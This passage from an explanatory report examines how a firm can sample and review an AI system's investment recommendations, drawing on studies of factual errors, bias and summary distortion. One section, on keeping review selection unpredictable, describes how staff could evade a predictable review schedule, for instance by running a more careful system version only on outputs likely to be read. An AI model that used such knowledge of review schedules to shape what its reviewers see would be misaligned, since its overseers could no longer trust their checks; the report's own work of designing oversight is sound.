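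Scores from an automatic checker can replace the pilot, but the results are mixed. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested this on 19 question-answering systems with 1,000 answers each, where people had already judged whether the cited evidence supported each answer. They grouped each system's answers by score and divided 250 human checks among the groups, either by group size or by each group's uncertainty as estimated from the scores. Using uncertainty instead of group size reduced the squared error for 13 of the 19 systems, but the changes ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the automatic scores for the top group were close to certainty, so its checks fell from 25 to five, even though people had accepted only 77% of its answers.

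Liu and colleagues therefore recommend starting with checks in proportion to group size. This gives up a modest amount of precision. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026), which used exam questions, allocation by size left about 91% of the squared error of a simple random sample, and allocation by estimated variability left about 84%. In the options case, allocation by size leaves 97%, and even perfect knowledge of the error rates lowers that only to 84%. A firm with a year of reviews can try allocating by estimated variability to gain precision, as long as it sets a minimum number of reviews for every group.

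### Sampling by value

Auditors often want to know how much money is wrong rather than how many items are. In monetary-unit sampling, each dollar has an equal chance of selection, so an item's chance is proportional to its value. Suppose the month's 20,000 recommendations involve trades worth $400 million. Software lines up all the dollars, divides them into 300 intervals of $1.33 million and picks one dollar at random from each. The reviewer reads the recommendation each selected dollar belongs to. A $20,000 trade has a 1.5% chance of selection, a $200,000 trade has a 15% chance, and any trade of at least $2.67 million is certain to be selected because it must cover a whole interval.

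The share of selected dollars that belong to faulty recommendations estimates the share of money traded on faulty advice, which may be much higher or lower than the share of recommendations that are faulty. To estimate the latter, the firm again has to weight each selected recommendation by the inverse of its selection probability, which gives small trades large weights.

According to HighBond's *Monetary unit sampling*, a manual for audit software, the method works best when there are few errors, more overstatements than understatements, and no items worth zero dollars. A recommendation to hold a position breaks the last condition because it involves no trade. Understatements are a problem because they make an item less likely to be selected. If a model misreads a client's profile and recommends selling $2,000 of shares instead of $200,000, the mistake reduces the chance of selection from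 15% to 0.15%. Small trades are also unlikely to be selected when they are correctly stated, even though one may be half of a client's savings.

A firm can sample hold recommendations separately, selecting them by the value of the whole position. It would still need a random sample that ignores value to learn how customers with small accounts are faring.

### Reading only what looks suspicious

If the firm uses all 300 reviews on options, it finds 30 faulty recommendations on average, about seven times as many as with a simple random sample. That is a good use of the reviewers' time if the firm only wants to correct as many errors as it can this month. With targeted review, the firm can also follow leads that a random draw ignores. The OCC's examiners consider customer complaints, growth areas and earlier findings when they choose where to look, then check whether seemingly isolated errors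 have a common cause.

But 190 of the month's 290 faulty recommendations are outside options, where the chance of selection is zero. Weighting cannot correct for this because it would require dividing by zero. If the error rate outside options tripled to 3%, the number of faulty recommendations would rise from 290 to 670, but the reviewers would still find 30 errors in 300 recommendations on options.

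The same selection bias arises when a firm reads only the outputs with low reported confidence, because this under-represents confident errors, as Choi and colleagues point out. The bias can also reinforce itself. If reviewers looked only at options last year and the firm ranks risks by where they found errors, options will rank first again.

### What a mixed design buys

The firm could both find errors and measure them by drawing 200 recommendations at random from the whole list and another 100 at random from the options recommendations. The table compares this design with the others, omitting the small correction for sampling from a finite list.

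| Design | Options read | Others read | Faulty items found, on average | Standard error of the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 from one list | 15 | 285 | 4.4 | 0.69 points |
| 150 from each group | 150 | 150 | 16.5 | 0.78 points |
| Neyman allocation | 41 | 259 | 6.7 | 0.63 points |
| 200 from the whole list, 100 more from options | 110 | 190 | 12.9 | 0.70 points |
| Options only | 300 | 0 | 30 | No estimate |

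With the mixed design, reviewers find three times as many errors as with a simple random sample, and the estimate of the overall rate is almost as precise. The firm can weight the extra 100 in that estimate because they are a random draw from a group of known size. If a compliance officer instead picks them because of complaints or a hunch, nobody knows their selection probabilities. The firm should then report those errors separately and estimate the rate from the 200 random items alone, which gives a standard error of 0.85 points.

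US tax audits provide the best real-world test of such a mixture. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audited a stratified random sample of about 15,000 returns a year to measure how much tax people under-reported, and audited returns that looked risky to recover money. The IRS also used the random sample to train the model that picked the risky returns.

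Henderson and colleagues then replayed nine years of data from the random audits, with each method choosing 600 returns a year from more than 10,000. Picking the returns with the highest predicted adjustments recovered $43.6 million, compared with $12.7 million for random picks. But the model trained on those returns misjudged the average adjustment by 16.4%. Making 10% of the picks random reduced this bias by a factor of more than 2.5.

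They also tested a method that gives riskier returns a higher chance of selection and then weights each result by the inverse of that chance. One version recovered 3.2 times as much money as random picking, and its estimate was nearly unbiased but varied 1.7 times as much from run to run. The method includes an optional minimum chance of selection for every risk group, because very small chances lead to very large weights. At the trading firm, if a low-risk recommendation had one chance in 1,000 of selection, a single error would add five percentage points to the estimated error rate. The exact tax figures do not carry over, since the IRS was counting dollars recovered and the trading firm is counting faulty recommendations, but the firm faces the same trade-off between finding more faults and getting a stable estimate.

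The Office of Thrift Supervision's *Sampling* (1995) set out a similar arrangement, telling examiners at the former US regulator of savings institutions to use both systematic and risk-focused samples. In 2015, the PCAOB's chairman asked whether adding some randomly selected audits to its inspections would help it judge how widespread deficiencies were (Whitehouse, 2015).

### Daily reading or a monthly batch

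The firm can draw its 300 recommendations in one batch at the end of the month or read 15 on each of the 20 trading days. Both schedules estimate the month's error rate about equally well, but daily checks can catch a new fault much sooner.

Suppose a change in a data feed causes a new kind of error in 2% of recommendations, or 20 a day. The chance that a day's 15 reviews include at least one of them is 1 − 0.98<sup>15</sup>, or 26%. On average, the first one reaches a reviewer after about 3.8 days (1/0.26), when the system has issued about 76 faulty recommendations. In about one case in twenty, it takes more than ten days, and by then the system has issued over 200. If the reviewer recognises only 70% of the faulty recommendations, the average rises to 5.2 days and about 105 faulty recommendations.

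With a monthly batch, a fault that starts on the first trading day affects 400 recommendations before the firm draws its sample. If the same reviewers then work through the batch at 15 a day, they take another 3.8 days on average to reach a faulty one, and by then the fault has affected about 476 recommendations.

The percentage of output that the firm reads affects how soon a fault reaches a reviewer, although it hardly affects the precision of an estimate. Reviewers read one recommendation in 67, so roughly 67 faulty ones go out for each faulty one they read, whether the fault is common or rare. (The 76 above is slightly higher because the firm draws only at the end of each day.) A fault that affects one recommendation in 1,000 produces one faulty item a day, so it takes about 67 trading days, or more than three months, to reach a reviewer. Reading twice as many recommendations would roughly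 halve the delay.

A firm could also set its review rate by how long it can tolerate a fault going undetected. *Timely inspection and deterrence*, a paper on checking compliance with formal agreements, defines a "critical time" as the longest an inspector may take to detect a violation. Suppose a fault affects 2% of recommendations, and the firm wants a 95% chance of sampling at least one of them within five trading days. It would need to review 149 recommendations in that time, or about 30 a day, which is twice what its reviewers can manage.

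Reviewers can sample a faulty recommendation without noticing that something has changed. At the usual error rate of 1.45%, they already find an error about every five days. Unless somebody traces each error to its cause, the first sign of the broken feed will look like an ordinary mistake.

Daily samples also need to be weighted by the number of recommendations issued that day. If the system issues 3,000 recommendations instead of the usual 1,000 because companies are reporting results, each one's chance of being among the 15 reviewed falls from 1.5% to 0.5%. Each recommendation reviewed that day should therefore count three times as much as one from an ordinary day.

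### Extra review after a change

New faults are especially likely after a firm replaces the model, rewrites the prompt or switches data supplier. The OCC suggests that the period under review could start when a bank's processes change. Australia's securities regulator, ASIC, expects firms to review automated advice more closely after the algorithm changes.

The trading firm would have to read 149 of a day's recommendations to have a 95% chance of catching a new 2% fault on its first day. It would then have 151 reviews left for the other 19 days, or about eight a day, and the average delay in catching any later 2% fault would rise from 3.8 to 6.7 days. If the firm knows about a change in advance, it can avoid some of this added delay by running the new version on last week's inputs and reading the drafts before any client gets one. This test would not reveal faults that depend on new market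 conditions.

Some changes come without notice, such as a supplier updating a hosted model or altering the format of a price file, so the firm has to continue the routine daily sample to catch them. It also has to weight the extra reviews it does after a change separately, so that they don't dominate the month's estimate.

### Keeping the selection unpredictable

Staff can easily get around the checks if they know that reviewers read options recommendations on Friday afternoons. A product manager whose bonus depends on sales of the firm's own bond fund could edit the prompt to favour that fund. An engineer under pressure to report a low error rate could use a slower, more careful version of the system only for the recommendations that reviewers are likely to read.

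Game theorists have studied inspection problems since the arms-control negotiations of the 1960s. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys models in which an inspector with limited resources faces somebody who may want to hide a violation. In the simplest case, the inspector announces how often inspections will happen and sticks to it. According to *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026), deterrence requires the probability of an audit times the penalty to be at least as large as the gain from cheating.

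Random review deters systematic manipulation far better than it deters a single improper act. At a 1.5% chance of review, the penalty for an improper recommendation that earns someone $1,000 would have to be about $67,000 to offset the expected gain, even if the reviewer always recognises the fault. At the 15% chance for options in the equal split, $6,700 would be enough. A change to the prompt that affects 400 recommendations is much riskier for the person who makes it, because the month's random sample has a 99.8% chance of including at least one of them.

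Deterrence also depends on how often the inspected person expects to be audited. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025) models a company that does not know whether its inspector is able to carry out audits. Each missed audit makes the company expect fewer in future, which weakens deterrence even if the inspector is trying hard. An audit can interrupt this decline even if it finds nothing wrong. A trading firm has the same problem if its reviewers skip their daily 15 whenever they are busy, because the people who run the system will notice.

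The firm can publish the rate of review and the groups it samples more heavily, because nobody can work out from these which recommendations reviewers will read. It should keep the individual selections secret and draw them after the system has issued the day's recommendations. Someone outside the team that builds or runs the system should make the draw, and the system's inputs should not indicate that a recommendation is likely to be reviewed.

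This theory applies to people, but much of it does not apply to the model. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) assumes that anyone who breaks the rules does so strategically. A language model does not weigh a gain against a penalty when it misreads a filing, so if the firm raises the chance of review from 1.5% to 15% and changes nothing else, the model will misread filings as often as before.

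This difference affects which groups of recommendations the firm can safely leave unread. *Optimal hybrid tax enforcement* (2026) presents a theoretical model of tax audits on companies. Under the best policy in the model, the tax authority audits some classes of company just often enough to make them report truthfully, and exempts other classes when auditing them is not worth the cost. If a firm exempted whole groups of AI recommendations in the same way, it would not know their error rates. The threat of review would also not reduce errors in the groups that reviewers do read.

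Reviews improve a model only if somebody uses the results, for example by fixing the data feed, rewriting the prompt or training the model on reviewers' marks. If reviewers mark only options recommendations, the model may improve on those but not on others.

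## What full checking of AI investment memos found

The error rates in the examples so far were invented. Measuring a real one requires checking every claim in a large number of AI texts against the sources. Gong, Luo and colleagues did this for investment memos, using software for most of the checking. Their counts show how common factual errors are in these memos and how easily a reviewer who reads only part of a memo will miss them.

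### Writing and checking 1,440 memos

The memos cover 30 large companies, three in each of ten sectors, over 12 quarters. Four AI agents, running on GPT-5.5 (Codex), Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and qwen3.8-flash, each wrote one memo per company per quarter, or 360 apiece. For each memo, the agent received the same instructions and a set of official documents, such as the company's filing, its earnings release and the transcript of its call with analysts. It had to write 900 to 1,200 words plus a table of key figures, use only those documents, and say when a figure was not disclosed.

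Drafting a memo cost about $1.50 with GPT-5.5 and four cents with the Qwen model. Checking one by hand would be expensive, because the average memo contains 54 claims and a person who needs two minutes for each would spend nearly two hours on it.

The checking software first split the memos into 77,272 claims and noted how to check each one, such as by looking up a figure, recalculating a change or finding a passage that supports a stated cause. It then searched each memo's own bundle for evidence. Finally, it compared each claim with the evidence using fixed rules and assigned it one of five labels. The table shows the results for the Home Depot memo.

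| Label | Meaning | Claims in the Home Depot memo |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | The documents match the claim | 14 |
| Partially verified | Some figures match, or the evidence is related but inconclusive | 11 |
| Unverified | The software found no matching evidence | 4 |
| Not applicable | The statement is a judgement or disclaimer, with no fact to check | 11 |
| Refuted | The documents contradict the claim | 7 |

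The rules call for caution in applying the last label. The memo's figure for customer transactions did not exactly match the one the software retrieved, but the software labeled it "partially verified" because the evidence was ambiguous.

### Why the errors cluster

The software refuted fewer than 2% of each agent's claims, but about 40% of memos contained at least one refuted claim. For Codex, the share was 37%, far below the 68% expected if errors were independent.

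One possible reason for the gap is that investment memos repeat their main figures by design, so one misreading can easily produce several false claims. In the Home Depot memo, which Codex wrote, seven refuted claims came from four mistakes. Three came from the mistake that comparable sales growth was undisclosed, and two gave a wrong figure for sales per square foot, according to the software. The other two were that US sales and foreign sales were undisclosed.

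Claude's errors were less clustered than Codex's. Its memos contained about 50 claims each, and 1.28% of those claims were refuted. If errors had occurred independently, 47% of its memos would have contained at least one, but at most 41% did. Claude's affected memos averaged about 1.6 refuted claims, compared with three for Codex.

A qualitative review of the errors, excluding those in Qwen's memos, sorted them into four patterns: time, unit, context and concept. A memo may give a full-year figure as a quarterly one, label thousands as millions, attribute one division's figure to the whole company, or present adjusted profit as profit under accounting standards. A reviewer may miss these errors because a search of the filing will find the number, and the reviewer may then move on without reading the column heading.

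### How far to trust the labels

People checked 200 of the refuted labels and confirmed 188, or 94%. If those 200 were a random draw, between about 3% and 10% of all refuted labels are wrong. In some of the mistakes, the software had compared a quarterly figure with full-year evidence. These errors probably do not change the overall picture. Codex had about 400 refuted claims in 133 memos. Even if 6% of those labels are wrong, and each wrong one was the only refuted claim in its memo, the share of Codex memos with a refuted claim would fall only from 37% to 30%.

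Errors that the software missed are a bigger problem, and the Home Depot memo contains some. The memo covers one quarter, but its sales figures for three product lines are almost certainly annual. The software labeled them "partially verified". The memo also gives operating cash flow of $19.8 billion for a quarter in which operating income was $4.5 billion. The cash flow figure is almost certainly annual too, but the software marked it "verified" because it matched a number in the documents. A reader who knows roughly how much a retailer earns in a quarter could have caught both errors without any search.

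One memo cannot show how often this happens. Gong, Luo and colleagues planned an audit of the "verified" labels to find out, but the first version of their preprint, dated 4 November 2026, has placeholders where the results should be. If half of Claude's claims were labelled "verified" and 2% of those were wrong, that would add one percentage point to its rate of 1.28%. Until the audit results appear, it is safest to treat the refuted rates as covering only the errors that the software could recognise.

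The unverified claims may include more errors. A model may use events from after the quarter that were in its training data, although the instructions forbid it. The bundle often contains nothing that confirms or contradicts such a claim, so it may stay unverified.

Human audits are also uncertain, because reviewers can judge the same output very differently. *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025) used a language model to identify the sources and methods in each segment of research reports, and had two students independently judge the model's output on 198 randomly selected segments. One student found 79% of the outputs fully correct and the other 92%, so they disagreed on at least 25 segments. The measured error rate was therefore 21% or 8%, depending on the reviewer.

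The memos also differ from trading recommendations in ways that could make the error rate higher or lower. The instructions ruled out ratings, valuations and price targets, so the agents never had to work with live prices or a client's circumstances, which left fewer opportunities for error. But a memo contains many more claims than a typical recommendation, and the counts include minor errors.

### Reading a few claims or the whole text

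A reviewer with two hours could check all the claims in one memo or a few claims in each of ten, but checking a few claims per memo is a poor way to find out which memos are faulty. If the reviewer picks five claims at random from a faulty Claude memo, the chance of finding at least one refuted claim is only about 15%. For a faulty Codex memo it is about 22%, because those memos contain more errors.

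If one claim in a 50-claim memo is wrong, the reviewer must read 48 claims to have a 95% chance of reaching it. If two are wrong, the reviewer must still read 39 to have the same chance of reaching at least one, so in practice the reviewer has to read the whole memo.

Partial reading also greatly understates the share of memos with errors. Suppose 40% of memos contain a refuted claim, and reviewers check five claims in each of 300 memos. They would find an error in about 6% of the memos. Reporting that 6% of memos are faulty would understate the true rate by a factor of nearly seven, even if the reviewers recognised every false claim they read. The firm could correct for this by dividing by 15%, the share of faulty memos the reviewers would catch, but only if it already knew how many errors a faulty memo usually contains.

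The 1,500 claims in that exercise would still give a good estimate of the claim-level rate, provided the reviewers drew them at random. To estimate the memo-level rate to within ten percentage points, the firm would need to check about 92 whole memos, or 4,600 claims. To estimate it to within five points, the firm would need about 370 memos, or 18,400 claims. Reviewers can save some work by stopping at the first error in a memo, but they have to check every claim in a memo that has none.

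Reviewing whole items is much more practical when the text is shorter. If the hypothetical firm's recommendations contain ten checkable claims each, and 1.28% of claims are wrong, at most 12.8% of recommendations are faulty. If each faulty recommendation contains three errors, the share drops to about 4.3%. Out of 20,000 recommendations a month, roughly 850 to 2,560 would therefore be faulty. This range is only a rough guide, since nobody has shown that the claim-level error rate for memos also applies to recommendations. It does suggest that the 1% limit on faulty recommendations used in the earlier examples may be hard to meet if any factual error counts.

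### When the source does not support the claim

Other researchers have reported much higher rates, partly because they counted different things. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026), by a team at JPMorgan Chase, compared professional research on 25 US companies with reports by four "deep research" agents, which search the web in many steps before they write. The reports include advice to buy, hold or sell, so they are closer to trading recommendations than the memos are. A language model extracted between 19 and 30 claims per report on average, and other models compared each claim with the web page cited for it.

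Each agent wrote in the style of two research firms. The table shows the shares of claims that the cited page did and did not support. For the remaining claims, the link was too general, led to changing content or did not open.

| Agent | Supported, style A | Not supported, style A | Supported, style B | Not supported, style B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 86.0% | 11.2% | 83.0% | 10.8% |
| Gemini | 69.6% | 17.3% | 45.0% | 11.7% |
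| Grok | 53.2% | 34.1% | 40.6% | 45.7% |
| Perplexity | 75.6% | 18.5% | 81.0% | 17.2% |

An unsupported claim can still be true. One report gave the wrong date for the end of the British competition authority's investigation into Amazon, putting it in February 2024 when the cited page gives 3 November. Another correctly put Amazon's share count at about 10.6 billion, but cited a page that does not mention it. A third gave the right price for a takeover, but linked to a page that apparently never existed. All three count against the agent, although only the first would mislead a client about the facts. The closest equivalent for Claude's memos, the share of claims that were refuted or unverified, was nearly 12%, about the same as the unsupported share for OpenAI's agent.

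The agents used models from 2025, so their exact rates are probably out of date, but the differences between the columns are still useful for designing a spot-check. For Gemini, changing the style of the report cut the supported share from about 70% to 45%, mostly because many more of its links could not be checked. An error rate measured before a firm rewrites its report template may therefore not apply afterward.

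The types of error also differed between agents. Among unsupported numerical claims, ratings of companies' environmental and social records were most common for OpenAI and Gemini, while those from Grok and Perplexity more often involved items from financial statements. A reviewer's checklist based on one agent's mistakes could therefore miss many of another's. Some errors could be found without checking a source. For example, one report assumed that revenue would grow by 8% a year, while its own table implied 9.9%.

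An average report by OpenAI's agent in style A had about 2.6 unsupported claims out of 23, so a check of five random claims would have about a 45% chance of including at least one. Brief checks can expose a bad system quickly, but they become much less informative as the system improves and errors become rarer.

Haque and colleagues also checked the professional analysts' work. For one firm, the checking model supported 76% of claims, could not verify 19% and marked 5% as errors. Some of the claims marked as errors reflected only rounding or conflicts between sources, such as an acquisition price of $6 billion where a company release gave $6.5 billion. The analysts' reports often lacked citations, so the model had to find its own evidence, and the 5% cannot be compared directly with the agents' error rates. A firm that finds errors in 5% of an AI system's claims should run the same check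 on its human analysts before concluding that the AI is worse.

### When the model has to calculate

Models also make more errors when they have to calculate a figure rather than copy it. In *VeriFin*, Hall, Shome and Eiers (2026) built 600 questions from the annual filings of 28 US companies by removing a total from a financial statement and asking models to calculate it. To find Apple's operating expenses in 2025, for example, the model had to add $34,550 million for research and development to $27,601 million for selling and administration. In the main comparison, 92 of the 600 answers (15%) were wrong. On 67 numerical questions from an older test, 21 answers (31%) were wrong.

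These answers are easy to mark because a checker can get the correct total from the company's own filing. The rate is much higher than the 1% to 2% for the memos, where many claims repeat a figure printed in an earnings release. The models and definitions also differ, so calculation may not explain the whole gap. Still, a firm with limited time has good reason to check calculated figures, such as growth rates and position sizes, before copied ones. Software can do much of that checking, although the existing automatic checkers that Hall and colleagues tested each accepted between six and all 92 of the wrong answers.

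### Errors in actual stock ratings

The best evidence on actual stock recommendations describes the errors but does not count them. In *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, a working paper from Spain's securities regulator, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity to rate the 35 shares in the country's main index each month from April 2025 to January 2026. The models had to find current data on the web and turn it into a score between 0 and 1.

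Many of the mistakes resemble those in the memos. One model combined earnings for 2025 with a share price from 2024. Another misread a row in a table and took the wrong price-to-earnings ratio. Other mistakes came from the use of live data and scoring, and could hardly have occurred in the memo study. One model rated the Spanish travel-technology group Amadeus using the accounts of a different company, Amadeus Fire. One invented a closing price, and one calculated a weighted score of 0.71 when its own inputs gave 0.56. Models also treated a low price-to-earnings ratio as a bad sign, when it may mean that a share is cheap. A reviewer who checked only whether the ratio was correct would have missed this mistake.

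Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk chose not to publish error rates because the rates depend so heavily on the prompt, the model and chance. That is a fair reason not to give a general figure, but it also means that a firm has to measure its own system's error rate.

Investment results are a poor substitute for that measurement because they don't show how many ratings contained an error. Over ten months, portfolios based on the ratings beat the index by an average of 3.04% a month when people corrected the models' mistakes, compared with 2.24% without corrections. But the models correctly predicted performance relative to the index for slightly fewer stocks with corrections (57.1%) than without (57.9%).

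## Faults that single recommendations do not show

Suppose a reviewer approves advice to a 35-year-old woman to keep 60% of her savings in shares, because the figures are correct and the reasons are sensible. A colleague approves the same advice for a 62-year-old man with half her income. Either approval is defensible on its own, and only someone who compared the two files would ask why age and income made no difference. Reading more files one at a time doesn't help, because reviewers would approve those too.

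### Advice that ignores most of the client

*One Size Fits None* looked for this fault across 1,000 fictional clients, generated by software so that age, income, savings, debts and other characteristics varied almost independently of one another. Four OpenAI models each divided every client's money among 20 products and explained how the client's profile had led to the choice. The researchers then trained a statistical model to predict each allocation from the profile and measured how much each characteristic contributed to the prediction. The table shows how much the client's stated risk tolerance contributed to the predicted share invested in equities.

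| Model | Without web search | With required web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 80.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 68.9% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 53.5% | 62.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.3% | 51.1% |

Income hardly affected the allocations, and age and time horizon usually affected them far less than risk tolerance did. However, the cash holdings GPT-5.4 recommended depended more on the client's liquid assets than on anything else, and all four models recommended tax-advantaged accounts mainly to clients saving for education. Searching the web made portfolios more diversified, but it also made the three GPT-5.4 models' portfolios more alike from client to client.

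Nobody knows how much weight risk tolerance should get, and earlier researchers cited in *One Size Fits None* regard a strong response to it as broadly appropriate. The counterargument is that suitability also depends on how large a loss the client can bear, so a sound adviser's allocations should not be predictable from one answer about willingness to take risk. This argument is persuasive for GPT-4o's 88%, but much less clearly so for GPT-5.4's 55%.

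A firm could fit the same kind of statistical model to its own log of 20,000 recommendations a month without anyone reading them. The results would be harder to interpret than those from invented clients, because older real clients may also be richer and more cautious, and the firm could not then separate the effects of age, wealth and caution.

### Changing one thing at a time

In a paired test, the firm sends the system two prompts that differ in one attribute and compares the advice. It also sends some prompts twice unchanged to see how much the advice varies by chance. Before the test, the firm has to decide whether the attribute should affect the advice. For example, identical advice suggests a fault if the client's retirement moves from 20 years away to two, and so does different advice if only the client's gender changes.

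Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Same Person, Different Advice*, tested seven recent models on 800 US households that had answered the same question about willingness to take risk in 2007 and again in 2009. Each model advised every household twice, once with each answer, with all other facts kept at their 2007 values. The recommended share in stocks differed by 10 to 16 percentage points on average, and by 24 to 35 points for households whose answer had changed. Repeating an identical prompt changed the share by only 0.6 to 4.2 points.

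In the wider panel, 41% changed their answer, but the average answer barely moved. Some households' attitudes may really have changed during the 2008 financial crisis, but a second test, on people who answered six months apart with no crisis in between, still produced swings of 11 to 18 points. Bakshi and colleagues' results show that a client who ticks the neighbouring box on a different day may get a very different portfolio, though they do not claim to know the right allocation for anyone. A reviewer who has only one of the two answers will find that the advice matches it.

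Another test paired each of 100 households with every answer on a scale from 0 to 10. When the answer was 0, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks for any household, regardless of age, wealth or time horizon.

Paired tests can also check a remedy. When Bakshi and colleagues told the models that the risk answer was unreliable, most of them gave steadier advice, but clients who had refused all financial risk were advised to hold 22% in stocks on average, up from 4%. Asking the client about a changed answer worked much better. In a scripted test where the client corrected a mistake when asked, the average swing fell from 33.5 points to 1.9, and the models still responded to changes that the client confirmed.

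Differences by gender are much smaller. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) collected requests for advice from about 950 US adults, kept those that did not reveal the writer's gender, and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. With GPT-5.2, the female label lowered the recommended share in diversified stock funds by 0.54 percentage points (standard error 0.15), or $2,160 on a $400,000 account. Labels for race had no clear effect. Whatever the label, requests written by women lowered the share by a further 0.96 points compared with those written by men, because women raised different topics.

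No reviewer could see a half-point difference in recommended stock share in a client's file, and even a large sample of ordinary recommendations might miss it. If recommended stock shares vary between clients with a standard deviation of 20 points, a firm needs about 43,000 recommendations, half to men and half to women, for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.54 points. A paired test removes the differences between clients. If chance differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 5 points, roughly that of the noisiest model in the test by Bakshi and colleagues, around 670 pairs are enough. Software can compare the percentages in the 1,340 answers without anyone reading them.

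The pairs have to cover the attributes that matter among the firm's own clients. *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (2026) contains 31,734 responses from GPT-4o to invented people in India who make the same request but differ in gender, caste, district, education and other attributes. A test of gender alone could miss a difference that affects only women of one caste. An explicit label may also fail to trigger bias that a name or writing style would. Choukhmane and colleagues point out that model providers may have trained their systems to ignore statements like "I am Black".

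### Preferences for certain companies

A model may also be biased for or against particular shares. A reviewer who reads a well-argued recommendation to buy a large technology company cannot tell whether the model would have recommended a small manufacturer on the same evidence. *Your AI, Not Your View* (Lee, Lee et al., 2025) tested this by giving six models equally strong invented arguments for buying and for selling each of 427 well-known US stocks. Each argument predicted a price change of 5%. For each stock, the models had to choose between buying and selling ten times, with the arguments in a new order each time.

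The preference score is the absolute difference between the number of "buy" and "sell" answers, divided by ten. A model that always gives the same answer scores 1, and one that answers at random averages about 0.25. Llama 4 Scout scored between 0.75 and 0.96, depending on the sector, so its answers depended very little on the balanced evidence. GPT-4.1 scored between 0.34 and 0.48, not far above chance. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 0.86 for the largest quarter of companies and 0.67 for the smallest. Because the score doesn't distinguish "buy" from "sell", this difference shows only that the model was more consistent about large companies, although Lee and colleagues interpret it as a preference for them. In a separate test, four of the six models significantly favoured arguments for betting against a recent price trend over arguments for following it.

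Lee and colleagues then tested whether opposing arguments would change the models' choices. When they supplied only arguments against a model's preferred choice, the model nearly always switched. When they included some arguments for that choice, the models switched much less often, even though most of the arguments still opposed it. Making the opposing arguments stronger had a limited effect. When those arguments predicted a 15% price change and the supporting ones predicted 5%, most models still switched less than 60% of the time.

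These results come from 2024 and 2025 models. Lee and colleagues also caution that their design does not suit reasoning models, which can compare the numbers and calculate the better choice. A firm would need to run the test on its own system, using balanced evidence for a few hundred companies of different sizes and sectors. Counting "buy" recommendations in its log is a weaker test, because large companies may have been the better purchases that month.

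### Summaries that change the decision

Many systems first shorten a long document and then base their recommendation on the summary. If the summary leaves out a warning, the recommendation may still follow logically from the summary and contain no false statement. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often summarizing changes the outcome. The texts were 297 transcripts of earnings calls and management's discussion of results from 300 quarterly filings. GPT-5.4 mini cut each text to 4–5% of its length. Two other models then read either the original or the summary and judged whether the company's outlook was good, neutral or bad.

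Reading a summary instead of the original changed the judgement for 31.5% of the filings and 24.9% of the calls. Some of this change was due to chance, since rereading the original changed the judgement for 7.0% of filings and 5.7% of calls. The summaries tended to keep headline results and drop the details needed to interpret them. Caveats, comparisons and offsetting facts made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the summaries. Lee and colleagues restored such details to the filing summaries that had changed the judgement, and the original judgement returned in 37% of cases, compared with 16% to 19% when they added the same number of other facts. When the model was told to preserve context, the share of filings with a changed judgement fell to 21.2%.

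The readers in this experiment were models, and a human analyst might react differently to a missing caveat. But the experiment is quite realistic for a firm whose system passes summaries from one model to another. A reviewer can catch the fault by reading the whole filing, which takes far longer than checking the quoted figures. The firm could instead have the system write each recommendation twice, once from the full document and once from the summary, and compare the advice. Running the full document a second time would measure chance variation. If the firm's rates were similar to those for the filings, about 40 documents would give an 80% chance of detecting the problem.

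### Many clients in the same trade

Advice that is sound for one client can cause trouble when hundreds receive it at once. Suppose a company's filing leads the system to recommend that 400 clients each sell 160 shares on the same day, for a total of 64,000 shares. If about 50,000 of the company's shares usually trade in a day, these sales would lower the price the clients get, though the same sales would have no noticeable effect on a large chip maker's stock. The day's 15 random reviews would include about six of these recommendations, and reviewers could correctly pass every one.

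To find crowding within a firm, software only has to add up the recommended trades in each security and compare them with its normal trading volume. The hard part is predicting whether separate systems will make the same trades. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, studied this by asking seven models how they would trade in 64 market scenarios. They removed the part of each response that reflected the gap between the price and the share's stated true value, and measured how closely the remaining parts moved together. If *N* models have an average correlation of *ρ*, and each has a variance of *σ*², the variance of their average is

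(1 − *ρ*)*σ*²/*N* + *ρσ*²

Adding more models shrinks the first term but leaves the second unchanged. In the experiment, a single model had a variance of 0.021, and no number of models could bring the variance of their average below 0.010, so mixing models removed at most about half of the variation. Pairs of more capable models were also more alike, and sharing a provider made no significant difference. This comparison has only 21 pairs, all built from the same seven models, so it is weaker evidence than 21 independent observations.

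Similar behaviour among models can help or harm a market. In a simulated market where the models received accurate information, Ross and colleagues found that prices stayed closer to true value as language models made up more of the traders. When every model read commentary claiming that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high, pricing errors rose to five to seven times those in a market of random traders. The commentary also told the models to trade on the lower value, so part of the effect came from the models following instructions.

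Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulated AI advisers serving many clients, using one provider's 80.5% share of worldwide chatbot use. The advisers' views had about as much variety as those of two independent investors, however many clients they served. Spreading clients evenly across many providers raised that number only to 3.5. Shared views caused crowding in individual securities, but sales across the whole market came mainly from automatic rules that cut risk when prices fell or became volatile. Varying those rules, spreading out the trades and limiting total selling together reduced the most severe market-wide falls caused by the advisers' trading by 63%, while using more providers made almost no difference.

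*The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes an investment system with many AI agents and warns that, if they all use one base model, apparent diversification may become "a single hidden bet". It suggests rerunning the system with a mixture of models. A firm could do this with the same few hundred client profiles and count how often the recommended trades match. Matches would not show whether the models share an insight or an error, and the results from Ross and colleagues suggest that different providers' models may have quite a lot in common.

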